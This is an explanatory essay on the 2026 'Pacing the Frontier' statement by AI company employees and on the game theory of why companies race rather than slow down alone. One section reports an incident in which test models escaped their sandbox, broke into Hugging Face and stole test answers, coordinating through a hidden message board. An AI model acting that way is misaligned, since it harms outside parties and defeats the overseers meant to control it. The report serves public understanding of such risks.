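# Why frontier AI workers ask governments to bind their own employers

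## What have frontier AI workers asked governments to do?

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several smaller AI companies released *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement asking the US government to help develop ways to slow the most advanced AI development, including their own employers' work. These employers are frontier AI companies, also called labs, which train the most capable general AI models. More than 1,300 employees had signed the statement by early August. Smaller groups of AI workers have made other public appeals since 2024, some to governments and some to the companies themselves.

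"Pacing" here means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems develop, across all leading developers at once, so one company slowing down by itself would not count.

### The argument and the request

The statement is seven sentences long, and the request comes in the last. The signatories begin by saying that AI could make the future dramatically better, though nobody can guarantee it. They then report that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which means having AI systems develop better AI systems. They concede that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. Without relying on any particular forecast, they assert that there is a "real risk" that capabilities will outgrow "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

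The signatories write that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and the world has no technical or governance tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development as a whole. If one company could usefully gain the time by itself, or if the tools already existed, the signatories would have little reason to go to a government.

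The workers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They present this as building on work already under way to monitor releases of frontier models. The background, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta…* (2026), is that the Trump administration had spent the previous two months restricting frontier models and releasing them selectively, with few published rules. Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

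The statement does not call for a slowdown now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had spoken to many of the signatories and that "they don't want a pause". He said they want to have the option later, with a third party's support. The signatories ask for the tools needed for a binding rule, one that a public authority can enforce with penalties, but they do not ask for the rule itself. They leave open whether and when anyone should use the tools.

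The signatories also leave open what the tools are, and they endorse none of the more specific proposals in circulation at the time. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* (2026) lists a few. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had suggested an agency modelled on the US aviation regulator that could test frontier models and halt a dangerous release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wanted a body to review models before launch. Congressman Ted Lieu connected the statement with a proposed bill on an AI "kill switch".

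The Next Web collected immediate objections to the whole idea: that China would not wait, that the companies could simply stop by themselves, and that large companies were trying to keep rivals out. Other critics wanted stronger wording. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the statement, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), reprints a clause-by-clause critique by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. Soares welcomed the sentence on automated research and the plain request for help. He objected to the opening, arguing that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin a joint statement by saying that the bridge could make for better commutes. He also thought "emerging risks" would make a casual reader think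 of AI models breaking into other companies' computers, while many signatories would have in mind machines that replace humanity. He wanted the statement to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control.

Mowshowitz agreed that the wording is ambiguous but defended it as a deliberate choice. He argued that it let people with quite different estimates of the danger sign, and that many would not have signed if it had used the word "stop". The signatories' remarks support this. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that failing to plan for one would be negligent. He thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with. John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government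 got involved. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment risks at OpenAI, wrote that an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development, might become urgent in the near future. Their positions differ, but all three think somebody should build the means for a slowdown before it is needed.

### Automated research and the Hugging Face break-in

Two developments in the preceding weeks explain why the signatories wrote about control, and why they wrote in July.

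AI systems were doing a growing share of AI development. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), dates the first explicit call by a frontier company for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism to 4 June, when Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, adds that OpenAI had used GPT-5.6 Sol to cut its model-serving costs by 20%, and that the model Kimi K3 had designed a chip to run a small model built on its own architecture.

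The fear is that if each generation of AI does more of the work of building the next, new generations could arrive faster than human researchers could manage or check them. Specialists call this process recursive self-improvement. The figure for code shows that machines had largely taken over one important part of the work. It does not show that AI could build its successors without people, because research also requires deciding what to try and judging what the results mean.

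In the other development, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers (*OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI had been testing how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, could carry out cyberattacks. To measure their full ability, it had made them less likely to refuse such tasks and had left out safeguards that it uses in its public products. The test environment gave the models no direct access to the internet.

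The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software at the edge of that environment and used it to get out. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, broke into its production systems using stolen credentials and further flaws, and took the solutions from a database. No one had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI concluded that they had been fixated on doing well in the test.

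Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the activity with its own testing, according to Nolan, and had already reported it to law enforcement. A further detail came out in August, after the first thousand people had signed. According to OpenAI's technical report, as described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to AI agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI also reported that the agents had reached other outside environments, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

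The incident is strong evidence for the statement's worry about control, because the models left the boundaries OpenAI had set and OpenAI was slow to understand what it was seeing. But the models were cheating on a test, not designing their successors, and OpenAI had asked them to attack other targets, so the incident is weak evidence about how fast automated research might run.

The incident probably affected the number of signatures more than the content of the text. The text does not mention Hugging Face, and Anthropic had called for a pause mechanism almost seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. Still, the incident alarmed many people beyond those who usually worry about AI safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had led the company to pause its own model training, Axios reported.

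### Who signed

The most detailed count comes from 28 July, the first day, when akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, made a plain-text copy of the public list, *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*. It has 1,134 signatories, of whom 867 gave a name and 267, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously, showing only their employer.

| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Share of all signatories |
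|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| All others | 18 | 2% |

The total was 1,171 in a slightly later copy of the site and 1,224 the day after publication, when Mowshowitz wrote his commentary. The latest exact figure is 1,324, which Willison gave on 2 August. Most of the support therefore arrived at once, which suggests that the organisers had collected it before publication.

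The share of each company's staff that signed is much less certain. The researcher Andrew Trask divided the signatures he found on the site on the evening of 28 July by the number of people who list each company as their employer on LinkedIn. In the figures Mowshowitz reprints, 546 of 5,567 people at Anthropic had signed (9.8%), as had 350 of 10,473 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 of 10,219 at Google DeepMind (1.9%).

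These percentages are rough. LinkedIn counts can include contractors and former employees, and they miss anyone without a profile. OpenAI's share depends heavily on which headcount is used; another 2026 figure, about 4,500, would put it near 8%. Google's signatories include people from outside its AI division, among them an executive in its cloud business, but the denominator is close to the size of that division alone. The ranking, with Anthropic well ahead, is more reliable than any of the individual percentages. Even at Anthropic, about nine in ten employees had not signed on the first day, but this doesn't show that they disagreed, since there is no record of how many had seen the text.

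The signatories are on average more senior than their colleagues. Amodei signed, as did his Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, chief research officer Mark Chen and head of safety Saachi Jain also signed. So did Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google. Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI and now at Safe Superintelligence, had signed by 2 August. Altman, Hassabis and Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg are not among the twenty leading names the site displayed in late July. Further down, the first-day list includes recruiters, account executives, a labour economist and a company lawyer, so "AI workers" is more accurate than "AI researchers".

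Some companies had few or no signatories. Nobody on the first-day list gave xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and by then part of SpaceX, as an employer. Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral had one signatory each, and Mistral's was anonymous. Thinking Machines had a handful. If the purpose is to slow all leading developers together, these gaps matter more than the total number of signatories, because the statement gives no evidence of what staff at those companies would accept.

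### Petition, disclosure and lobbying

People inside a company can try to influence a government in several ways, which carry different weight. A petition is a public request whose force depends on who signs it and how many people sign. A whistleblower is a worker who discloses wrongdoing or danger at an employer, often with information the employer wants kept confidential. One whistleblower is enough if the information is good. Lobbying here means a company's own effort to get the policy it wants, through its officers, money and official statements.

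*Pacing the Frontier* is a petition. Its signatories disclose no secrets, and the organisers state that all personal comments are made in a personal capacity. Companies and executives were also lobbying that week. Willison describes a letter of 24 July defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Microsoft led the letter, and 235 companies and organisations signed it, with OpenAI among the later signatories. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists Amodei's call on 27 July for "mandatory safety testing" and tighter controls on chips, and Zuckerberg's case the next day for spreading powerful AI widely.

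Amodei set out his company's position on 27 July, then signed the statement the next day as one of more than a thousand "employees". A chief executive is legally an employee, but he also sets the pace that the statement is about. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that pacing would restrain, officially endorsed the statement, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios.

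Allwork.Space's *More than 1100 tech workers urge U.S. to back global effort to pace advanced AI development* (2026) names two outside nonprofits that also supported the initiative, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Two former OpenAI employees, safety researcher Steven Adler and policy adviser Page Hedley, founded Guidelight, according to an article on Encode AI's site.

The 62 signatures from Meta are few, but each is probably better evidence of a view held independently of the employer than a signature from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive had signed and the company had asked for something similar in June, so an employee who signed was publicly agreeing with management. Signing was less comfortable at Meta, where Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" on the same day that the company's chief scientist signed, according to The Next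 Web.

### Other appeals since 2024

AI workers had made public appeals before, and most were more clearly separate from management. The main ones are these, by addressee.

- To employers, June 2024. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter, in which they asked for protection from retaliation when they speak about risks, as the South China Morning Post reported in *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections…* (2024).
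- To employers, February 2026. In "We Will Not Be Divided", more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees backed Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its AI for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous warfare, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The total later came to nearly a thousand, by the count in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits on military AI* (2026).
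- To a state government, September 2024. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies urged California's governor to sign SB 1047, a bill the legislature had passed to impose safety duties on developers of the largest models.
- To attorneys general, April 2025. Former OpenAI employees joined academics and nonprofits in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep OpenAI under the control of its nonprofit parent.
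- To a court, April 2025. Twelve former OpenAI employees sought to file a brief on the same question in Musk's lawsuit against the company.
- To investors, 2026. Before SpaceX's stock market flotation, former AI company staff and Guidelight wrote to investors about xAI's poor safety record, which they called an "unpriced" risk, according to the article on Encode AI's site.

Several of these appeals are not about the speed of AI development. The appeals to the attorneys general and the court concern who controls one company. "We Will Not Be Divided" concerns what customers may do with the technology. In that letter, workers wanted their employers to stand up to the government, which is almost the reverse of what they asked for in July.

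The other requests can be ranked by strength. The mildest is to protect people who speak up. "Right to Warn" asked employers for this, but linked the request to the absence of effective government oversight. A stronger request is to make companies disclose what they are doing and take precautions. Supporters of SB 1047 went furthest here, asking a governor to put a specific binding rule into force. The next request is to build the means to slow down. It is more ambitious than SB 1047 because it covers every leading developer in every country, but it commits the government to less in the short run because it asks nobody to accept a legal duty straight away. This later appeal drew more than ten times as many signatures as the one for SB 1047.

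The strongest request, a halt to development, appears in none of the workers' appeals listed here, whatever individual signatories think. It comes from a public letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, introduced in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* (2025) reproduces the letter's text, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time of the newsletter, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians of both left and right.

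## Why does no company slow down alone?

*Pacing the Frontier* bases its request on the claim that competition keeps each company from slowing down alone. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes this claim precise and shows what would have to be true for it to hold.

### Two companies, two games

Suppose two companies, A and B, must each decide whether to pace or to race without knowing the other's choice. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a company, counting everything it cares about, from profit to the chance of a catastrophe. The table gives A's payoffs in two versions of the situation. B's payoffs mirror them.

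| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 3 | 4 |
| A races, B paces | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| A paces, B races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. A should therefore race whatever B does. B has the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both paced.

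A promise from B to pace doesn't change A's best choice. Racing gets A 4 instead of 3 if B keeps the promise, and 2 instead of 1 if B breaks it. Let p be the probability A assigns to B pacing. Pacing is then worth 1 + 2p to A on average and racing is worth 2 + 2p, so racing is better by 1 however much A trusts B. The companies can both end up pacing only if something changes the payoffs, such as a legal penalty, or if they face the choice repeatedly and can respond to each other's earlier moves.

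The assurance game swaps two payoffs, so that pacing together is worth 4 and racing alone is worth 3. A still does better to race if B races (2 against 1), but now does better to pace if B paces (4 against 3). If p is the probability A gives to B pacing, then pacing is worth 1 + 3p on average and racing 2 + p, so A should pace when p is above one half. An inspection, a record of kept promises or a credible announcement can be enough if it raises A's confidence above that level. B needs the same confidence, and each needs to know that the other has it.

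Press coverage of the July statement usually described the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would race whatever the others did. The executives' own words fit that description, but they also fit a game in which each company would slow down if it expected the others to. In both games, the companies do better if they all slow down than if they all race, so a company in either would gladly sign a statement asking everyone to slow down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remark that "the Chinese won't pause", which Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes, also fits both. It could come from a player who would race regardless or from one who would race only because it expects the other side to.

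The games differ in what a company would do if it were certain that all its rivals had slowed down, and no frontier company has ever been in that position. Its choice would probably depend on how dangerous its leaders think the technology is. Leaders who think a lone racer will most likely win the market and survive would rather race alone than slow down together, while leaders who think a lone racer could well destroy itself and everyone else would rather slow down together. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to the same article. Someone who takes that figure seriously could easily prefer to slow down if all rivals did, as in an assurance game.

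The companies may have different payoffs. Suppose A has those of the assurance game and B has those of the prisoner's dilemma. B will race whatever A does. A can work this out, so it races too, because it gets 2 by racing and only 1 by slowing down alone. One leading company that is unconvinced of the danger can therefore keep all the others racing, even if they would keep a promise to slow down.

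### Hockey players without helmets

The economist Schelling (1973) opens *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* with the question of why professional hockey players went without helmets. *Newsweek* had looked into it after Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick. Bobby Hull of Chicago gave vanity as the reason. Many players thought a helmet would make them less effective, and others feared ridicule. One player called it foolish to go without a helmet but said he did so because the others did. If the league required helmets, he said, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind". Don Awrey was so shaken by Green's injury that he vowed to wear a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling notes that Boston's television viewers knew he did not wear one.

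In the better-known version, which the Taipei Times (2005) traces to Schelling's 1978 book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, hockey players skate without helmets but almost always vote for a helmet rule in secret ballots. These choices are consistent because a player who wears a helmet alone might be at a disadvantage on the ice, and voting for the rule carries no such risk.

The hockey helmet case combines a prisoner's dilemma with an assurance game. The writer James Surowiecki, in a passage reprinted in *N.H.L and fuel-economy*, explains that a bareheaded player had slightly better peripheral vision and looked fearless. Better vision is an advantage whatever the others wear, which creates a prisoner's dilemma. Ridicule for wearing a helmet would stop once most players wore one, so a player held back only by ridicule is in an assurance game. The analogy with AI is limited because a bareheaded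 player mainly endangers himself, whereas a company that races endangers people who have no part in the race.

Schelling extends the prisoner's dilemma to many players by defining k as the smallest number who would gain by restraining themselves while everyone else carries on. If k equals the total number of players, an agreement is worth joining only if everyone joins. If k is smaller, a group of at least k players can gain without the rest, although those who stay out do better still. In his example of whaling, if enough ships hunt without limit, the other whalers gain nothing from restraint, however many of them there are.

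Much of the disagreement about pacing is about how many companies must slow down together. Amodei estimates that American companies are at most a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A slowdown among American companies alone could therefore last about as long as their lead over Chinese models. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown (2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). On that view, an American coalition is too small and China probably has to join.

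### How teams trade safety for speed

A company can cut corners a little or a lot, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

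A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Armstrong and his co-authors call e "enmity". A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose all the teams choose the same safety level s, and one lowers it by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team also adds a risk of disaster to the races it would have won anyway, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if μ is at least en. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so each has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous, while the benefit of a small lead stays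 the same.

Two other cases give the teams more information. With μ set to 2, the formulas in the paper yield these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

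More teams, more enmity between them, and more knowledge of their capabilities usually raise the risk in this race. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a team that knows a rival is close takes risks to stay ahead. But if teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than corner-cutting, adding teams makes the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut corners. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than only their own.

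Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In the model, this is high enmity (e) towards one set of competitors, and it makes a company accept more danger from its own AI. But the model can't represent a pact in which each company slows down only as long as the others do, because its teams choose a safety level once and never see each other's choices in time to respond.

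### Models from 2025 and 2026

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three companies, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A company that finishes earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them wipes out all three. In the paper's main example, the racing companies put half their computing power into this research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch the same progress over 69 months and cut the chance to 6%.

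Gan explains the gap by asking how much danger a month of delay must remove before a company will accept it. The three companies acting together would accept a month's delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger, by 0.25 percentage points, just enough to make up for getting the prize later. A company racing on its own would require 8.3 points: the same 0.25 for getting the prize later, another 0.5 because it counts only a third of the danger it creates, and 7.5 because each month of delay lowers its chance of winning the prize.

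In the model, if one of the three companies slows alone to the pace a common rule would set, its rivals cut the share of computing power they use for research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. A voluntary pledge by all three would not hold in the model either, because each would gain by speeding up again.

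These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not empirical estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an AI Futures Project scenario, assumed that racing companies use half their computing power for research, and set the strength of the contest for the prize to produce that share. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Gan also assumed that each company chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole race.

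*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can watch each other and respond, and reaches a more hopeful answer. Each company can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate and sets the level up to which AI is safe. When the leading company goes above that level, it risks a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. Each company earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

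Whether profit-seeking firms can pace without a government depends on the level of risk. At low risk, either firm gains by breaking away, so permanent pacing cannot last. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both stable, much as in the assurance game. At high risk, pacing is still stable but constant racing is not, because a firm would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never does. Faster progress in safety, higher risk and more patient firms all favour pacing.

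In the intermediate case, a company can want mutual restraint and still be right not to begin it. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both stay safe for good. If the rival always races, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow by slowing down, against 0.3448 by racing at once. Although the loss is only about 1.5%, a firm that expects its rival to keep racing will race at once.

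Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion about information also differs from that of Armstrong and his co-authors. If firms keep their newest models hidden for some time before release, a firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can build up a lead before anyone notices, and in the intermediate case a long enough delay makes pacing impossible. Outside evaluators who can see unreleased models would help. The two results are compatible because a one-off race becomes more dangerous when firms know how close it is, while a continuing arrangement is safer when they can see who has cheated. The continuing version is more realistic because the companies release models every few months. But it assumes that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold lies, and in 2026 the companies' own researchers disagreed about that.

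Experiments with volunteers suggest that people respond to each other in this way. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) based their choices on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) sets out the payoffs of one such game. In each round, unsafe development earns 2.4 and safe development earns 1.0 if the rival plays safe, or 2.0 and 0.6 if the rival does not. The race lasts at least five rounds, the leader at the end takes a prize of 100, and unsafe choices build up a risk that matters only later. If real companies behave like the volunteers, the company that is behind will be the hardest to bring into a pacing arrangement.

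Competition can also encourage safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models spending to prevent toxic output, misuse and misinformation. In the model, firms that build products on another company's AI generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because they compete for customers. The company that supplies the AI may spend too little, because it doesn't collect the full value of the safety it provides. Amodei claims that competition for recruits helps too. He tells people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Competition of this kind can improve practices that customers and recruits notice, but it is much less likely to make a company accept falling behind its rivals.

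### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities in its models, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. Less than four months later, it called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would drop a promise to stop alone and ask for one that binds everybody. A company that had come to find its own promise inconvenient would do the same, so the sequence of events isn't enough to determine Anthropic's motive.

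OpenAI, which had already paused training after the Hugging Face break-in, announced another partial pause in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk under its own safety framework, and Altman said that unreleased models were showing signs of misalignment. Days earlier, Anthropic had published a 186-page report concluding that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards. OpenAI later released Astra. In late September it shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did poorly in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). By November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

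On 30 November, Amodei announced what looked like the biggest sacrifice so far (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable.

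The AI Futures Project modeled what this would achieve. Lifland reports that the six-week delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model separately and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days, and the 60-day wait that Amodei wants governments to require delays it by 126. During the wait, researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

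All these estimates come from one family of models, and medians don't reflect the wide range of outcomes. The estimates still show that delaying one stage of training delays the arrival of dangerous AI by much less. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 km/h to 85.

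### Can a company slow down alone after all?

One objection is that these episodes contradict the claim they are meant to illustrate, since OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down without a law requiring it and neither collapsed. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of Amodei's announcement, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but investors do not appear to have punished the company.

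The objection succeeds against the simplest form of the claim. Companies can delay a release or a training run for some weeks, and they have reasons to do so. A model that breaks into other firms' computers is a legal and commercial problem for its maker. A delay can also help a company keep its staff. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI leaders beg* that some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to stop training new models. For a short delay, then, the payoff from pacing alone is probably better than the 1 in the table.

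In 2026, no company slowed down for long enough to lose its position. Both companies kept other research going during their pauses. If the estimate of two to three days is roughly right, Anthropic gave up little of its progress towards more powerful AI, so the delay is a poor test of how much a company would sacrifice. Neither company's pause visibly led another company to pause. The events of 2026 are therefore consistent with the narrower claim that no company will slow down alone for long enough to change the course of the whole field.

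A harder objection is that "we have no choice" is an excuse. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over the race with OpenAI, wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that they were "gambling with our lives". The game theory models don't settle this objection, because they show only which choice is better for a company given its payoffs, and the company partly decides what those payoffs include. In Gan's model, each company counts only a third of the danger it creates for the industry, and none counts the losses of people outside it. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies took account of the harm to society.

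The 2025 paper *Against racing to AGI* disputes the payoffs in the argument that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side should race whatever the other does. It argues that racing raises the risk of disaster and makes opponents more likely to race, and that advocates of racing may overestimate the reward for winning. If so, racing may not be in a company's or a country's own interest, and the apparent dilemma comes partly from a mistaken belief about that reward.

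Gan's own figures also weaken the excuse. In the main example, one company that slowed down alone would still lower the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points. An executive who believed in a danger of that size could hardly call slowing down pointless. The executive could say that the company would lose its lead, which is a reason for wanting everyone bound by the same rule, but that doesn't mean the company has no choice.

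## Why ask for a law instead of an agreement between companies?

An agreement between rival AI companies is easy to break unless somebody penalises the company that breaks it, and in the United States such an agreement may be illegal. Without these problems, the companies might not need a government to write a common rule, because there are only a handful of leading ones and by mid-September 2026 the heads of most of them had said publicly that development should slow down.

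### Ulysses and his crew

A commitment device is an arrangement someone makes now to remove or penalise an option that will tempt them later. The standard example comes from Homer. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He plugged his crew's ears with wax, had them tie him to the mast, and told them to tie him tighter if he begged for release.

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster used the story of Ulysses as a model of imperfect rationality. For Elster, people bind themselves when they make one decision now to make another more likely later, and the first decision has to work through something in the outside world. A private resolution doesn't count, because whoever makes it can drop it. Ulysses did bind himself in this sense, because he couldn't overrule the rope or the crew, though the crew were reliable only because they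 couldn't hear the song.

Schelling, who wrote about hockey players wanting a helmet rule, was more interested in how binding oneself affects other people. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he pointed out that companies have a legal right to be sued. Without it, they would find it hard to borrow money or sign contracts, because nobody could hold them to their promises. In a later essay he described an addiction clinic in Denver where patients could deposit a letter confessing their cocaine use. A doctor might address the letter to the state medical board. The clinic tested patients at random and mailed the letter if a test was positive. The arrangement had a penalty, a chance of detection and an outsider to enforce it, and a law on AI would need all three.

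A company may want such a device because it doesn't trust its own future judgment. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in February 2026, when the promise had begun to matter. Amodei still writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but the people who would have to reach that conclusion would lose the most from it. His statement is a resolution in Elster's sense, and nobody outside the company could enforce it.

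Binding rivals is a different problem from overcoming weak will. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would still race after long reflection. It wants a way to restrain its rivals, and it accepts the same restraint in return.

The July statement addresses both problems. The signatories want tools that could slow all frontier AI development, including at rival companies, and they make no exception for their own employers. Most of them would also be constraining other people's future decisions, since their managers and those managers' successors decide whether to race or slow down.

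Elster later became more sceptical about using the Ulysses story in politics. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he cites the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who held that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. That claim is too strong for the July signatories, whose own work and shares would be at stake. But it is fair to ask whether any specific rule a company proposes would bind the company itself or only others.

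### How large the penalty must be

In the prisoner's dilemma between companies A and B, a company gets 3 if both pace, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 1 if it paces alone. Suppose a law imposes a penalty F, in the same units, on any company that races. If the authorities catch and penalize a racing company with probability p, the average penalty for racing is pF.

- If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 − pF by racing.
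- If B races, A gets 1 by pacing and 2 − pF by racing.

In both cases, A does better by pacing once pF exceeds 1, the amount A gains by racing. The same law applies to B, so neither needs to trust the other. Both pace, get 3 instead of 2, and pay no penalty.

F must be above 2 if the authorities catch half of all violations, and above 10 if they catch one in ten. Ten is more than twice the best outcome in the game. A company can't lose more than it has, so beyond some point a bigger fine can't make up for poor detection. The gain from racing may also grow as AI becomes more valuable, and a fine Congress fixed in dollars would then fall below the threshold.

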